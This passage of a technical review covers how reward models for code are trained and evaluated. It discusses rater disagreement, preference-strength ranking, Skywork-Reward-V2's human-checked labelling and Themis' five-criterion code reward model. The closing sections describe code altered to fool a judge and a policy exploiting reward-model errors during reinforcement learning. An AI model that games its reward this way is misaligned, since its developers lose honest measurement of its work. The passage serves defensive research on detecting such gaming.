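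The researchers then trained reward models, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each set. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average winning probability of 79% when the raters had agreed and 80% when they had been divided. Training on every individual label lowered both figures to about 66%, so the probabilities still did not distinguish pairs the raters had agreed on from pairs that had divided them.

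Their alternative gives each answer an average score and a variance, so the model can represent disagreement about it. During training, a difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. The researchers scored each model on how well it picked out the divisive pairs, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect.

| Trained on MultiPref | Accuracy on raters' choices | Picking out divisive pairs |
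|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 |
| Average and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 0.62 |

The new model lost no accuracy and was better at finding disputed pairs, but its score of 0.62 on that task is still poor. A developer could use the model to choose which pairs to send to an engineer, but not to determine why raters disagree. For code, the developer should run tests first, since they can settle many disagreements about correctness.

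### Learning from the strength of a preference

A bare choice trains the reward model in the same way whether the rater found it obvious or nearly impossible. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to recover this information by ranking whole comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. If s₁ is the score gap in the stronger comparison and s₂ the gap in the weaker one, ResponseRank gives the ranking this probability:

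```
P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)
```

The 1 in each denominator represents a tie, with a gap of zero. Gaps of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 46% in the right order and 14% in the wrong order. Training therefore pushes both gaps above zero, as usual, and makes the first larger than the second. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The researchers tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, repeating each training run 30 times. They used RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, to compare the results with those of ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

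| Sign of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| The four raters agreed | 3.0 points better |
| The rater said "clearly better" | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| The rater answered quickly | No benefit |

Response time may have failed because it included the time MultiPref's raters spent filling in reasons and categories, so it did not measure how hard the choice was. The weak result for stated strength of preference contrasts with NVIDIA's gain from weighting choices by strength. The methods and data differ, so it remains unclear how much weight a rater's "much better" should get.

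When rater agreement was used to measure preference strength, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. This saves money only if the developer already planned to buy four labels per pair. Agreement is also a risky measure when raters share a bias. If all four raters choose the tidy function with the bug, ResponseRank will treat this as one of the strongest preferences in the data.

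### Human checking combined with model labelling

Experts cannot label millions of pairs, so some developers have people check a small part and use models to extend their judgements to the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million. Their process ran in a loop:

1. People checked a set of pairs under written rules. They could use search engines and AI models, and for code they had a model run it, but they were responsible for the verdict.
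2. The researchers trained a reward model and compared its choices with the human ones.
3. They searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those the reward model had got wrong.
4. Several AI models labelled the new pairs, after seeing similar examples with human labels.

After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continued without people. Models relabelled only the pairs on which the latest reward model disagreed with the existing label.

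In a test of the first round, labels from AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI models similar human-labelled examples improved their labels enough to add 0.9 points. Current models would probably label better unaided than those of 2025, so the gap between AI-only and human-checked labels may have narrowed.

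A second test kept the people the same and changed what they had to work with. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs:

| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI models and the full rules | 74.2 |

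The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the 3.2-point gain in the last row is convincing but the 0.4-point gain in the second row is not. For these annotators, better tools and instructions helped far more than adding another human opinion.

The researchers also reversed the labels on many of the 14 million pairs they had discarded and added them back, and the average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were presumably backwards, so the process was good at finding mistakes as well as removing them.

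### A code reward model with five criteria

Skywork's models learned from general conversations, whereas *Themis* trained reward models specifically for code, using more than 350,000 preference pairs in eight programming languages. Each pair compares code on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. Many pairs come from merged GitHub commits. After several AI models agreed on the purpose of a commit, the newer version of the code was treated as the preferred one. Other pairs come from programming contests or from answers to which a model had added bugs. Nobody hired raters, so the engineers' judgement enters mainly through the changes they chose to make and merge.

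The reward model scores code on the criterion given in an instruction. The project tested this on about 8,900 pairs. The table compares three 8-billion-parameter models. The first is Skywork's, the best existing model of that size on this test.

| Criterion | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Themis, correctness pairs only | Themis, all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 87.3% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Speed | 64.6% | 58.8% | 83.7% |
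| Memory use | 71.6% | 70.1% | 92.0% |
| Readability and maintainability | 75.1% | 62.3% | 86.1% |
| Security | 75.0% | 75.6% | 93.3% |

A reward model trained only on correctness was little better than chance at judging speed. Training on all five criteria improved results on each, including correctness, though that model also saw many more pairs. Leaving out the instructions that name a criterion lowered the average from 89.8% to 87.9%. Merging five separately trained models did much worse, at 77.1%, probably because each had learned to score on a different scale.

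Part of the test set comes from the same kind of commits as the training data, which gives Themis an advantage over Skywork's model. The project used different code bases and later dates for the test, so Themis had not seen the answers in training. The project also tested both models on pairs containing code altered to fool a judge. The 8-billion-parameter Themis model was right on 72% to 75% of these, depending on the language, and Skywork's on about 57%. A model trained with either reward model would still have many errors to exploit.

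The security figure measures how well Themis recognises known fixes, most of which other AI models had classified as security fixes. It does not mean that Themis has the judgement of a security specialist. The data would not include a vulnerability that the engineers never noticed.

### Changing only the raters' expertise

None of these experiments shows how labelers' expertise affects a reward model. Skywork's test gave the same people different tools. *Themis* used engineers' past changes and had no crowd labels to compare them with. Jha compared experts and crowd workers on the same pairs but did not train a reward model on either set of labels.

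MultiPref already has the labels needed for a first experiment, with two from experts and two from crowd workers for each pair. A researcher could train one reward model on the expert labels and another on the crowd labels, using the same pairs, starting model and number of labels. The researcher would need to repeat each run, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, since a small difference could be chance. The test items should have correct answers from an outside source. Testing on held-out MultiPref labels would not measure label quality, because each reward model would probably do best on labels from the group it was trained on.

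For engineering work, the same experiment would require new labels on pairs of code with hidden tests. It should include a third group, made up of crowd workers who can run the code. Skywork's results suggest that these workers might close much of the gap with experts. Without this group, a developer could pay for expertise when better tools would have been enough.

### Checking the reward model before and after use

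A developer should first test the reward model on items with known answers that were not used in training and come from different code bases. The items should include tidy code that fails and plain code that works. The developer should also use more than one benchmark, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench often brought no improvement on newer tests.

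Results should be reported for each criterion, because an average can hide a score too low to be useful on one criterion. Themis's correctness-only model averaged 78.6% overall but scored 58.8% on speed. A margin of error of roughly four percentage points requires about 400 items per criterion, or about 2,000 for five criteria.

To check the reward model on maintainability and design, the developer needs a panel of experts who did not supply the training labels, because those who did may share the bias that the check is supposed to find. If three engineers each judge 200 pairs, at 7.8 minutes a pair and $100 an hour, the panel would cost about $7,800. The developer should compare the reward model's agreement with each engineer to the engineers' agreement with one another.

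A reward model can pass all of these checks and still be unsuitable for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that scored coding agents' attempts to fix reported problems. Selecting the best of several attempts with the first model raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 percentage points, and with the second by 4.5. When the scores were used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the first model produced steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

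Selecting the best attempt depends only on which one gets the top score. Suppose two correct attempts score 0.9 and 0.2, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.5. Selection works perfectly, but reinforcement learning uses all four scores and would discourage the second correct attempt. Shum and colleagues therefore measured two other properties:

| | Model that trained well | Model that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
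| Chance that a correct attempt outscores a wrong one | 76% | 67% |
| Average gap between the score and the actual success rate | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Since the two models differed on both measures, the comparison cannot show which measure matters more. Both are easy to calculate from items with known answers, and both depend on the amount of training data. In a later experiment, the average gap was 0.48 for a reward model trained on 500 examples and 0.07 for one trained on 100,000. Those labels came from tests, but the result suggests that a few hundred expert labels alone may not be enough to train a good reward model.

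The best results came from adding the reward model's score to the test result. An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. The score could distinguish between two failed attempts, and the tests limited the effect of wrong scores.

The last check takes place during reinforcement learning, because the model being trained will produce code unlike anything in the validation set. The developer should save outputs at regular intervals, run hidden tests on them and show a sample to the expert panel without revealing which version of the model wrote each one. If the reward keeps rising while the hidden test results stay flat or the panel rates the outputs lower, the model has started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The developer should stop the run, collect expert labels on the new outputs and retrain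 the reward model before continuing.
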